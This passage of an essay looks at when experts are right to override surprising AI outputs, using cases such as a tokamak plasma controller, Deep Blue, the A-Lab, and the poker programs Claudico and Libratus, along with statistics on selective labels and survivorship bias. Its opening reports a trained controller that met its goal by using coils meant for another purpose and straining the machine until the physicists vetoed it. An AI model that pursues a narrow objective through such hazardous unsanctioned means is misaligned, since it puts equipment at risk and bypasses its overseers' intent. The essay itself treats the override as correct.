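Whether an output was right can also depend on whose requirements count. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network by trial and error to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion machine that uses them to hold very hot gas, called plasma, in place. The physicists had spent years perfecting their own controllers and were sceptical. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher, says the physicists were in awe when the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, because they had thought it impossible.

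Then they saw that the controller had done so by using coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared something would break. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and it controlled the plasma without the strain.

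The physicists were right to reject the network's method, although they had been wrong to doubt that a network could do the job. They knew something about the machine that the training goal did not include, and a longer run of stable plasma would not have shown that they were wrong to reject the method. Nobody ran the machine until it broke to check their judgment, and doing so would have been a mistake. A story about an AI doing what physicists thought impossible would be accurate, but it would leave out that they overrode it.

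### Deep Blue's bug

People may also remember an error because somebody took it for brilliance. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ over six games. Kasparov won the first game. Deep Blue was already in serious trouble when it played a rook move on move 44 that lost at once, and the game ended after Kasparov's reply.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the statistician Nate Silver that the program had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. Finley (2012) reported this in *Wired* when Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* came out, and added that IBM fixed the bug between games. In Silver's account, Kasparov took the strange move as a sign of superior intelligence and was so shaken that it affected his play in the second game, which he lost. Silver later said in a documentary that the move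 was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, quoted the line, printed the positions and told readers to judge for themselves.

The bug itself is well supported. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* (BB+) quotes *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by another of the designers, Feng-hsiung Hsu. Hsu writes that the program had chosen a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game, and that the same bug had already made it lose a pawn in a training match. This does not quite fit Campbell's account, in which the program had not chosen a move, but both designers blame a bug.

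There is much less evidence about what Kasparov thought. Campbell was in a position to know what the program did, but not what its opponent was thinking. Even the origin of the line about superior intelligence is uncertain, since Finley attributes it to Campbell, while Boyd (2015) attributes it to Silver.

Kasparov himself, however, accused IBM of cheating in game 2, where, according to Friedel, the 36th move made him suspicious. He suspected that a human was secretly helping the computer, so he was not crediting the computer with superior intelligence. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, says that the game 1 move was "allegedly" the result of a bug and attributes to Silver the idea that it affected game 2. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* likewise treats the claim that the bug won Deep Blue the match as speculation.

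Press reports have made the story harder to check by mixing up the games. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) puts the crucial 44th move in the second game. A UALR Public Radio account (2014) brings in Campbell to explain what happened in game 2. Finley says the move came at the end of the first game or the beginning of the second, depending on who tells the story. He then quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising a refined move that defended "while ahead", but Deep Blue was not ahead at the end of game 1.

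At least three separate moves seem to have merged. The first is the rook move in game 1. The second is the 36th move of game 2, a pawn capture that the grandmaster John Nunn found remarkable because most computers of the time would have gone for more material. The third is Deep Blue's 44th move in game 2, which put its king on the wrong square. Kasparov resigned soon afterwards, and his friends told him the next morning that he could have forced a draw. Deep Blue's 44th move was bad in both games, which may be how the confusion started. The merged version is a better story than any of the three because the move caused by a bug is also the brilliant one.

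### The A-Lab's new materials

People sometimes tell a success story before anyone has settled whether it is true. The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in which robots mix and heat powders, while software interprets the results and adjusts the recipes. In November 2023 its developers announced in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 targeted new materials in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. This was a prominent claim that an AI system had found what people had not. It was not strictly a vindication, because as far as the record shows, no expert had rejected the targets beforehand.

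Chemists soon objected to how the software identified powders. It compared a powder's X-ray diffraction pattern, the way the crystals scatter X-rays, with the pattern calculated for the target. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Leeman and colleagues questioned whether the automated fitting was reliable and argued that it neglected compositional disorder. In a disordered compound, different elements share positions in the crystal instead of each having its own. Software that considers only ordered structures can mistake a known disordered material for a new ordered one. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), researchers using powder diffraction must fit both ordered and disordered models to the data to judge which kind of material they have.

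In *Author Correction* (2026), the developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied that readers had misinterpreted their claims of novelty. They said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This explanation is generous to the paper, because its original title included the words "novel materials". The title now says "inorganic materials", although *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) still cites the paper under its old title.

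The developers have a better case on identification. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They then analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36, with four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this work. The count is now 36 out of 57 targets, or 63%. So the A-Lab did make most of the materials it was reported to have made. The original headline also depended on how many of those materials are new to science, which is a separate question.

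Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as a proof of concept for MatterGen, its AI tool for proposing materials. Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new and came from the tool's training data. Chemists first made the disordered form in 1971.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* reports failures as well as successes. The researchers tried to make 34 materials from three large databases, all rated by calculations as stable or nearly stable. Three turned out to be ordered, stable and previously unreported. A fourth had a new structure, though chemists had reported its composition in 1974. That is a success rate of about one in ten. The A-Lab's 63% is not directly comparable, because it counts every target the lab managed to make, whether or not anyone had made it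 before.

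## What success stories can show about the success rate

The researchers who tried to make 34 candidate materials could state a success rate because they also counted their failures. People who collect stories usually don't have a count of failures, so they can calculate a rate from the stories only if they know the reporting ratio.

### Working back from the stories

Suppose experts have rejected N surprising outputs, and a share p of these, the vindication rate, were right after all. That makes N × p vindications and N × (1 − p) correct rejections. Call t the chance that a correct rejection becomes a story. A vindication is r times likelier to become one, so its chance is r × t. People therefore tell N × p × r × t stories of vindication and N × (1 − p) × t stories of correct rejection. Dividing the first number by the second removes N and t. If v is the share of vindications among the told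 stories, this leaves

v / (1 − v) = r × p / (1 − p)

In other words, the odds of a vindication among the stories are r times the odds among all rejections.

If a collection has 20 stories and 19 are vindications, the odds in the collection are 19 to 1. If vindications are 10 times as likely to be collected as failures (r = 10), the true odds are 1.9 to 1, and p, the share of rejected moves that were right, is about 66%. Experts would then be wrong in about two out of three rejections and should change their habits at once. If r is 1,000, the true odds are 0.019 to 1 and p is about 2%.

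| Reporting ratio r | Vindication rate p, given 19 vindications in 20 stories |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

Statisticians have long used the same correction. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, apply a version of it to wars. Each of their 303,814 observations is a pair of countries in a given year, and only 1,042 of these pairs were at war. A researcher can save a lot of work by studying all the wars and an equal number of randomly chosen peaceful pairs. Half of this sample is at war, but each war was about 291 times more likely to be included than each peaceful pair, so dividing the odds by 291 gives back the true rate of 0.34%. King and Zeng stress that this correction needs outside knowledge of the true share. Historians can work it out from a list of wars and a count of countries, but there is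 usually no such list of rejected AI outputs.

Medicine is one of the few fields where anyone can calculate r. Drug companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use them to seek approval, so failed trials remain visible in the FDA's records. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with the published papers. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the other 36, they had published only 3 without presenting them as successes. A positive trial was therefore about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in line with the FDA's judgment.

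Another 11 of the 36 appeared in papers that conveyed a positive result. In print, 94% of the trials looked positive, but the true figure was 51%. The formula works only if every story is labelled correctly, so failures relabelled as successes make even a corrected rate too high. Retelling AlphaGo's fifth game as a vindication is this kind of relabelling, because the experts had been right about move 58.

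The ratio varies widely, even within one field. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 depression trials, including the 74 from the earlier study, and its counts give an r of only about 3.4. Replication data in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) suggest that statistically significant results are over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. The same paper finds a ratio of about 3 for results showing that the minimum wage reduces employment.

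None of these ratios applies to AI stories. For ordinary AI errors, r is probably higher, because a discarded output often leaves no record, whereas a failed trial leaves a report that someone could publish. For memorable errors, r may be much lower, even below 1, because people also like to retell funny and alarming mistakes. So r, like v, depends on which stories a collector gathers.

### Why more stories do not help

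Collecting more stories does little to narrow the range for p when r is very uncertain. Suppose someone collects 2,000 stories instead of 20, and 1,900 of them are vindications. The sampling error in v is then only about one percentage point either way. If r were known to be 10, p would lie between about 61% and 70%. But if r could be anything from 10 to 1,000, p could be anything from about 1.5% to 70%.

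Large surveys can also have this problem. In 2021, a survey on Facebook asked about 250,000 American adults each week whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared the answers with official dose counts and found that by May the survey overstated uptake by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

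Bradley and colleagues explain this by writing the error as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is the spread of the true answers, about 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With 250,000 respondents out of some 255 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points. The usual margin of error ignores ρ and is close to zero for a sample this large, so, as they put it, "the larger the data size, the surer we fool ourselves". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, where states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Donald Trump's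 predicted vote share.

A story collector is worse off than these pollsters, who could at least compare their figures with a count of doses or votes.

Stories can also accumulate when vindications are very rare. Suppose experts reject 10,000 surprising outputs and 0.1% of the rejections, or ten, are mistaken. If people tell half of these as stories, there are five, enough for a persuasive talk. The other 9,990 rejections were correct. If people use AI ten times as much and the vindication rate halves, the number of stories grows fivefold. Someone who followed only the stories would think experts were getting worse at rejecting outputs, when they had actually improved.

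### What a single story can prove

One true story of a vindication proves that the success rate, p, is above zero. Several such stories can also give a lower bound if the total number of rejections is known. For example, if five of 10,000 rejections are confirmed vindications, p is at least 0.05%. The stories don't give an upper bound, because other vindications may have gone untold or undiscovered.

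Dharna and colleagues are justified in calling their stories of superhuman play "definitive proof" that AI can surpass humans on constrained problems. They also say that their work demonstrates that a tendency toward unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". This may well be true, and the stories do come from many different subfields, but it is a claim about frequency, and 26 stories that the organisers gathered by looking for surprises can't establish it.

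A story can also correct one belief even if it gives no evidence about the success rate. David Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge. Players could study that move in many positions and decide when it works without knowing how often AlphaGo's other odd moves were good.

### Trusting a program for its measured strength

Someone who wants experts to defer more to AI can best answer the survivorship objection by dropping the stories and citing AlphaGo's match record, which includes the game it lost.

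But a record like this is an average over everything the program did, and an expert has to decide about one disagreement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. The AI is right with probability a and the expert with probability h, and their errors are independent, meaning that one's being wrong does not make the other any more or less likely to be wrong. They disagree if the AI is right and the expert wrong, which has probability a(1 − h), or if the expert is right and the AI wrong, which has probability h(1 − a). If both are wrong, they give the same answer and nobody notices. So

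P(AI right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table applies this to 10,000 questions.

| AI accuracy a | Expert accuracy h | Only the AI is right | Only the expert is right | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 95% | 99% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 60% | 90% | 600 | 3,600 | 14% |

Following the AI is the better choice exactly when a is greater than h. In the first row, an expert who always overrides the AI rejects 1,900 right answers to prevent 400 errors. In the second row, the AI is just as accurate, but overriding it is right five times out of six.

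The first two rows can describe the same expert. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time overall, but feels sure about 40% of the questions and is right about 99% of those. The expert must then be right about 67% of the time on the rest. If the AI is right 95% of the time on both kinds of question, it is right in about 90% of the disagreements where the expert is unsure and 16% of those where the expert is sure. The sensible policy is to defer to the AI when the expert is unsure and override it when the expert is sure, rather than always trusting one or the other.

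This depends on the expert being right as often as they think they are. If the expert's sure answers are right only 95% of the time, the expert and this AI are equally likely to be right when they disagree. Experts therefore need a record of how their confident judgements turned out, just as the AI needs a record of its answers. Even a 16% chance that the AI is right may justify an easy check.

This formula predicts the vindication rate without the reporting ratio. It uses two accuracies that people can measure, as they have begun to do for AI in mathematics. But both accuracies must come from the kind of case in dispute.

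### Where the errors are not independent

The same questions may be hard for both the AI and the expert. They are then wrong together more often than if their errors were independent, so they disagree less. In the first row of the table, both would be wrong on 100 of the 10,000 questions by chance. If they are both wrong on 400 instead, only the AI is right on 1,600 and only the expert on 100, so the AI is right in 94% of the disagreements, up from 83%. In the second row, shared errors raise the expert's share in the same way. Shared errors therefore increase the share of disagreements in which the more accurate of the two is right, and they never change which one is right more often.

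A kind of case in which the AI does much worse than its average can reverse it. Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, had such weaknesses. In spring 2015 it played 80,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any number of their chips, against four leading professionals. The winner of a hand takes the pot, which is the chips bet so far. The game has too many possible bets to calculate them all, so Claudico had worked out its strategy for a limited set of bet sizes and treated any other bet by an opponent as one of the nearest sizes in the set.

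*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015), written by one of Claudico's builders, describes two hands in which Claudico folded after rounding a raise the wrong way. In the first, it had put in close to 10,000 chips, half of what it started with, but because it had rounded down an opponent's raise, it was using a strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000. Calling would have been profitable if it won about 25% of the time, and against the cards its opponent actually held it would have won about 33%. In the second, it folded after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, went through the log files with Ganzfried and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico was using.

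Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness and its play in the last betting round, where it made new calculations during the hand, its greatest strength, so no single value of a describes the program. An expert who knew about the rounding could confidently reject a strange fold after an unusual raise and still respect a strange bet in the last round. The professionals could also choose to make unusual raises, which would make the bad cases more common than in any earlier test.

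Most real questions also have more than two possible answers, so an expert and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. Showing that the AI's answer is wrong therefore does not show that the expert's is right. For example, if the AI solves 10% of a set of hard problems and the expert 20%, and their wrong answers never match, the AI is right in only about 8% of the disagreements and the expert in about 18%. In nearly three quarters of them, both are wrong. In Go, both can also be right, because two different moves may be equally good.

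### Why poker experts distrusted huge bets

Professionals normally bet between half the pot and the whole pot, but Claudico sometimes bet ten times the pot or more. Polk remarked that no human player would risk $19,000 for a pot of $700 (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). A bet larger than the pot is called an overbet. Noam Brown, who worked on Claudico and later on its successor, Libratus, said professionals associated overbets with bad players who would go all-in, betting every chip they had, for no reason.

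The professionals' distrust was reasonable, given the players they had met. Poker players make similar inferences about limping, entering a hand by matching the minimum bet instead of raising. Ganzfried quotes a strategy book in which Phil Gordon says you can be fairly sure a limper is a bad player. Claudico, whose name is Latin for "I limp", limped with close to 10% of its hands and, according to the professionals' analysis, seems to have made a profit on those hands.

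A simplified game, which Ganzfried takes from a book by Ankenman and Chen, shows how an enormous bet can be correct. The pot holds 1 chip. Player 1 is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, knows which it is, and may bet up to n chips. Player 2 does not know and must call (match the bet) or fold. However large n is, Player 1's best strategy is to bet all n chips with every winning hand and with some of the losing ones.

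The amounts follow from making each player indifferent between their options. A bluff wins 1 chip if Player 2 folds and loses n if Player 2 calls, so it breaks even when Player 2 calls with probability 1/(n + 1). A winning hand then earns 1 + n/(n + 1) chips on average, which is 1.5 for a bet the size of the pot and about 1.95 for a bet of twenty times the pot. The larger bet earns more, but it works only if Player 1 also bluffs with the right share of losing hands, n/(n + 1), which is about 95% when n is 20. If Player 1 never bluffed, Player 2 could fold every time.

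An overbet from a bad player can therefore look exactly the same as one from an excellent player. They differ in which other hands the player would have bet the same way, and an opponent can't see that in a single hand, so it matters a great deal who made the bet. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's judgements about overbets are right 90% of the time. When the expert disagrees with a player who is right 60% of the time, the player is right in 14% of those disagreements. If the player is instead a program that is right 95% of the time, the figure rises to 68%. An expert who has learned about overbets only from weak players will therefore underestimate how often the program is right when they disagree.

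In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top professionals. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, say that its bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot. Brown recalls players with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes, wondering whether the program was bluffing. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, and that the probability of so large a result arising by luck was 0.0002. It had developed its basic strategy by playing against itself, raising the probability of actions that would have done better in earlier hands. It did not learn from human games, so the bad reputation of bets larger than the pot could not affect it.

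Dong Kim, who had also played Claudico, did best of the four. He said Libratus used perhaps 10 or 15 bet sizes, some in situations where he had previously thought they "didn't make sense", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. He thought doing this correctly would be far too complicated for a human. Brown says overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

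Libratus's victory alone does not prove that its overbets were good, just as AlphaGo's win in game 5 did not prove that move 58 was good. The theory and the professionals' later adoption of overbets are better evidence. A count of how every overbet fared would be better still. The material for that count exists, because each evening the team gave the professionals a log of all the cards Libratus had held that day.

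The professionals of 2015 had much less evidence. Claudico's predecessor had beaten other programs, but Tuomas Sandholm, who directed the project, said the team had no idea how Claudico would fare against top humans. It finished 732,713 chips behind. Spice and Watts, writing for the university and the casino that hosted the match, called this a statistical tie, while Ganzfried called it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Polk judged Claudico a good player but not a top one. Given that evidence, it was fair to distrust Claudico's strangest bets.

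Ganzfried discusses one of them, a bluff of about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700. The size of the bet looked absurd, but the real problem was the hand Claudico held. Three of the shared cards were spades, so an opponent with two more would have a flush, a very strong hand. The best hands for such a bluff include a spade, because each spade the bluffer holds is one the opponent can't have. Claudico had no spades, and its method put all the weakest hands into one group, so it could not separate good bluffing hands from bad ones.

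Claudico's builders reached the same diagnosis during the match and removed the large bets from its options for the last betting round. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the professionals' own analysis, Claudico had been profiting from those bets. The profit may have been luck, since a few huge pots can decide the total. Ganzfried wrote that he was still curious how well Claudico would have done if it had kept making the large bets.

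## When an override prevents the outcome from being seen

Claudico's builders overrode their own program by taking out some of its large bets, which also removed the evidence that could have shown whether they were right.

AlphaGo's doubters could only watch, so everyone saw what its moves led to. In a hospital, a court or a laboratory, the doubter is usually the person who decides. If a doctor declines a treatment that an AI recommends, the patient gets a different one, and nobody learns how the first would have worked. A judge who jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released never finds out whether that defendant would have come back for trial. A laboratory can still build a rejected design later, because the design stays on file, but only if someone is willing to pay for a design that an expert has already called wrong.

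### Selective labels and verification bias

Researchers call this selective labels, when a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A label is the recorded outcome that people use to train or test a system. Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant turns up for trial only if the judge releases them.

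The outcome is missing for only one side of the disagreement between expert and AI. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment records which of them was right. When the officer had refused an application that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record. Similarly, when an expert overrides a surprising AI output, there is usually no record of what would have happened if the expert had followed it.

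Medical researchers have known about a version of this problem for much longer and call it verification bias. It arises when a patient's result on one test affects whether doctors do the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats the two problems as closely related and cites Begg and Greenes (1983) for the medical one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

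Suppose 1,000 men take the PSA test and 100 of them have cancer. The test flags 200 men, including 70 of those with cancer. Doctors do biopsies on all 200 and on a random 80 of the 800 men with low readings, and find three cancers among those 80. Among the men who had biopsies, the test caught 70 of 73 cancers, or 96%, but among all 1,000 men it caught 70 of 100, or 70%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes Begg and Greenes's correction, which uses the checked patients to estimate results for the unchecked ones. Three cancers in 80 checked low readings become 30 in 800, which gives the right answer of 70%. But the correction multiplies a few cases by ten. If the doctors had happened to find one cancer among the 80, the corrected figure would be 88%, and if they had found five, it would be 58%.

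How the doctors chose the 80 also matters. If they preferred men with a family history of the disease, those men would have cancer more often than the other 720, and the correction would exaggerate how many cancers the test missed. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* similarly warns about referrals that depend on anything besides the test result. Incomplete testing is common in practice. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

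An expert's rejection of an AI output works much like a low PSA reading, in that it usually ends the matter without a check.

### The argument from lost discoveries

An untested override may have prevented a failure or blocked a correct output. The reporting ratio concerns outcomes that somebody knew and did not pass on. Here nobody knows the outcome, so even an honest account of everything people found out would omit these outcomes. Because both kinds of case are missing, the visible stories may overstate or understate the vindication rate.

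There is a good argument that the famous stories understate how often surprising AI outputs are right. They come largely from places where experts had no veto or where checking was easy. Nobody could stop AlphaGo's shoulder hit or Libratus's overbets, and Hodjat's team could test its odd routing rules on every possible case. Where an expert can block an output and testing it takes a lot of resources, vindications should be rare even if right outputs are common, because the veto prevents the trial that would show the output was right. Errors are easier to establish. Anyone can see from the plan that a lens 20 metres thick is absurd, but people often won't believe that a wrong-looking output is right until it works.

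The veto also affects what experts learn. A doctor may become more careful after accepting a bad recommendation and seeing the patient get worse, but will see nothing unusual after rejecting a good one. Over a career, experts learn from their mistaken acceptances but not from their mistaken rejections, so they may well come to reject too much. This seems to have happened in poker, where good players avoided overbets and had little chance to discover that they could work until the professionals faced an opponent they could not overrule. If other fields are like this, the lost discoveries could far outnumber the famous ones.

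Discoveries can disappear without trace when experts block them, but the argument includes no estimate of how often this happens. Nearly every step of it would apply equally to a machine that produced designs at random. Experts would block the designs, nobody would try them, and the experts would get no feedback, yet almost all of the rejections would be correct. A veto hides prevented disasters as thoroughly as lost discoveries. The argument therefore depends on how often a particular system is right when an expert objects, and there is no support for the assumption that this is fairly often. Its best examples also come from programs that had beaten top humans at games with a clear score, and these are a poor guide to weaker systems in other fields.

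Keeping an ordinary log for longer would not settle the dispute. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies a decision-maker and an adviser when only the chosen option's result is visible. In an example adapted from that paper, a person repeatedly chooses between a safe option worth 2 and a risky one that is worth 3 or 1 with equal probability. Before each choice, the person gets a hint about the risky option that is correct three times in four, and takes the risk only if the hint is favorable. An AI sees the same hint and agrees with the person whenever it is favorable. In a quarter of the cases with an unfavorable hint, the AI recommends the risky option anyway, and the person overrides it.

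Suppose the AI picks that quarter at random. The risky option would have succeeded in one in four overridden cases, so the vindication rate is 25%. Suppose instead the AI can tell when a bad hint is misleading, and recommends the risk only then. Bad hints mislead a quarter of the time, so the AI makes as many recommendations as before, but the vindication rate is 100%. The two logs would look the same however long they ran, because the AIs differ only in cases where the person played safe.

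Babichenko suggests asking both sides to forecast the result of whichever option the person takes, since the better-informed side should forecast more accurately. This might often help, but it would not here, because the smarter AI's extra knowledge is only about the risks that the person declines.

### What 100 checks can establish

Suppose a hospital has logged 1,000 overrides of surprising AI outputs. Staff later checked 100 of them and found that the AI had been right in 30. The vindication rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3% (30 cases), if the AI was wrong in all 900 unchecked cases, to 93% (930 cases), if it was right in all of them. The data can't narrow that range without an assumption about the unchecked cases.

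In general, if staff check a share c of the overrides and a share q of those outputs prove right, the vindication rate lies between

c × q and c × q + (1 − c)

This range is as wide as the unchecked share, 1 − c, regardless of the checks' results. Even 500 checks would leave a range of 50 percentage points.

If the staff had drawn their 100 cases at random, the estimate would be 30%, give or take 9 points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100)). The number of checks is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing the cases at random.

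Without a lottery, they might check the overrides that somebody later regretted, and then 30% is probably too high. Or they might check the cases that are quickest to settle, which are often obvious errors, and then 30% is probably too low. Someone who is confident that the unchecked outputs were right no more often than the checked ones can lower the upper bound from 93% to 30%, but the lower bound stays at 3%.

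Real data can leave ranges just as wide. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possibilities, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

D'Amour shows that for loans, the uncertainty depends on how many applicants the officers refused but the AI would have accepted. If there are 150, the AI might have made anywhere from 150 fewer to 150 more mistakes than the officers on those applicants.

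### Assuming that similar cases turn out alike

Without a lottery, narrowing the range requires a further assumption or a useful accident. The usual assumption is that cases with similar records turn out alike, whether or not anyone checked them. Suppose 200 of the hospital's overrides were about doses and 800 about diagnoses. Staff checked 80 of the dose cases and found the AI right in 28, or 35%. They checked 20 of the diagnosis cases and found it right in two, or 10%. Applying those rates to all the cases gives 70 + 80 = 150 right outputs, so the estimated vindication rate is 15%, half the raw figure of 30%.

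*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives the conditions under which this kind of reasoning produces an exact answer. Among cases with the same record, the outcomes people saw must be typical of the unseen ones. Every kind of case must also have a real chance of having its outcome seen.

Experts can easily leave some kinds of case with no visible outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the record contains everything relevant. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that if experts consistently make the decision that hides the outcome for one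 kind of case, the corrections have no known outcomes of that kind to draw on.

They propose treating the experts' decision as the right answer wherever experts are consistent. This may be sensible for the calls they study to a child-abuse hotline, where staff recognise some dangers that don't appear in the recorded outcomes. They acknowledge that experts can also be consistent because of a shared mistaken belief. The proposal can't be used to measure vindications, because it sets their rate to zero wherever experts agree.

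The similarity assumption also fails when experts act on things that nobody recorded, which D'Amour calls "intangibles". Imagine that an AI recommends the same unusual drug for 100 patients with identical records. The doctor agrees for 50 of them, and the drug helps 45. Applying that 90% rate to the other 50 implies that the AI was right about 45 of them too. But the doctor may have refused the drug for those patients because they looked too frail, and it might have helped only five of them, which would make the true vindication rate for the refusals 10%.

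The method works here only if the doctor knew nothing useful beyond the record, in which case the copied rate would be about right. Researchers study overrides largely to find out whether experts know useful things that the record leaves out.

A more cautious approach is to state how far wrong the assumption might be. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for this, in which researchers assume a limit on how much the unseen outcomes differ on average from seen ones with the same recorded features. If the hospital assumes that the share of unchecked outputs that were right is within 10 percentage points of the share for checked ones, and so between 20% and 40%, the overall vindication rate is between 21% and 39%. Allowing a difference of 20 points widens this to between 12% and 48%. Researchers can't determine the correct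 limit from the data. They have to choose it using knowledge of the field, and an enthusiast and a sceptic will probably choose different ones.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

Assigning cases by chance sometimes allows a better comparison. Many courts and offices assign cases by rota, and some people on the rota are stricter than others. Suppose a hospital sends surprising outputs at random to two reviewers. Reviewer A lets 60% through, and half of those turn out to be right. Reviewer B lets 80% through, and 45% of those are right. Because the assignment was random, both reviewers should have received about the same mix of right and wrong outputs.

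B accepted 80% of the outputs, and 45% of those were right, so at least 36% of all outputs were right. If everything B blocked was also right, the figure is 56%. Right outputs that A accepted account for 30 of those percentage points, which leaves between 6 and 26 points among the 40% of outputs that A overrode. A's vindication rate is therefore between 15% and 65%. A's record alone would have allowed anything from 0% to 100%, and narrowing that range did not require anyone to try an output that A blocked.

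Researchers can extrapolate to get a single number. The share of accepted outputs that were right fell from 50% to 45% as the share let through rose from 60% to 80%. If that trend continues in a straight line, 40 of every 100 outputs would be right if a reviewer let everything through. A accepted 30 of those, so A's 40 overrides would include the other 10, a vindication rate of 25%.

Angelova and colleagues do something similar with 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges. They estimate outcomes under a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone at or below a given risk score, because almost all of those defendants' outcomes would be seen. Judges in the city worked in shifts, and cases were assigned almost at random within each shift. The method depends on this, so a hospital that sent its hardest cases to its most senior reviewer could not use it this way.

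The reviewer must also affect the outcome only by accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) give the example of patent examiners, who would break this rule if they also advised the firms. A reviewer who quietly corrects a dose before letting the recommendation through breaks it too, because the AI then gets credit for the reviewer's fix.

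Many studies of this type also assume that all the decision-makers would rank the cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since people weigh criteria differently and the less skilled make more mistakes. They cite research on radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency, and a study of judges who sat together on panels, which found that disagreements over ranking were common but too mild to distort the estimates much. The bounds on reviewer A don't require a shared ranking, and neither does the method of Angelova and colleagues, which relies on the extrapolation instead.

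For surprising outputs, the extrapolation is probably the weakest part. If every reviewer blocks the strangest fifth of the outputs, no reviewer's record includes them, and extending the line from 80% to 100% means guessing about the outputs that most resemble move 37. The extrapolation was easier with bail decisions because judges released 83% of defendants overall, and many released an even larger share of low-risk defendants. A hospital could fill the gap by employing an extremely lenient reviewer, but that reviewer might also approve harmful outputs.

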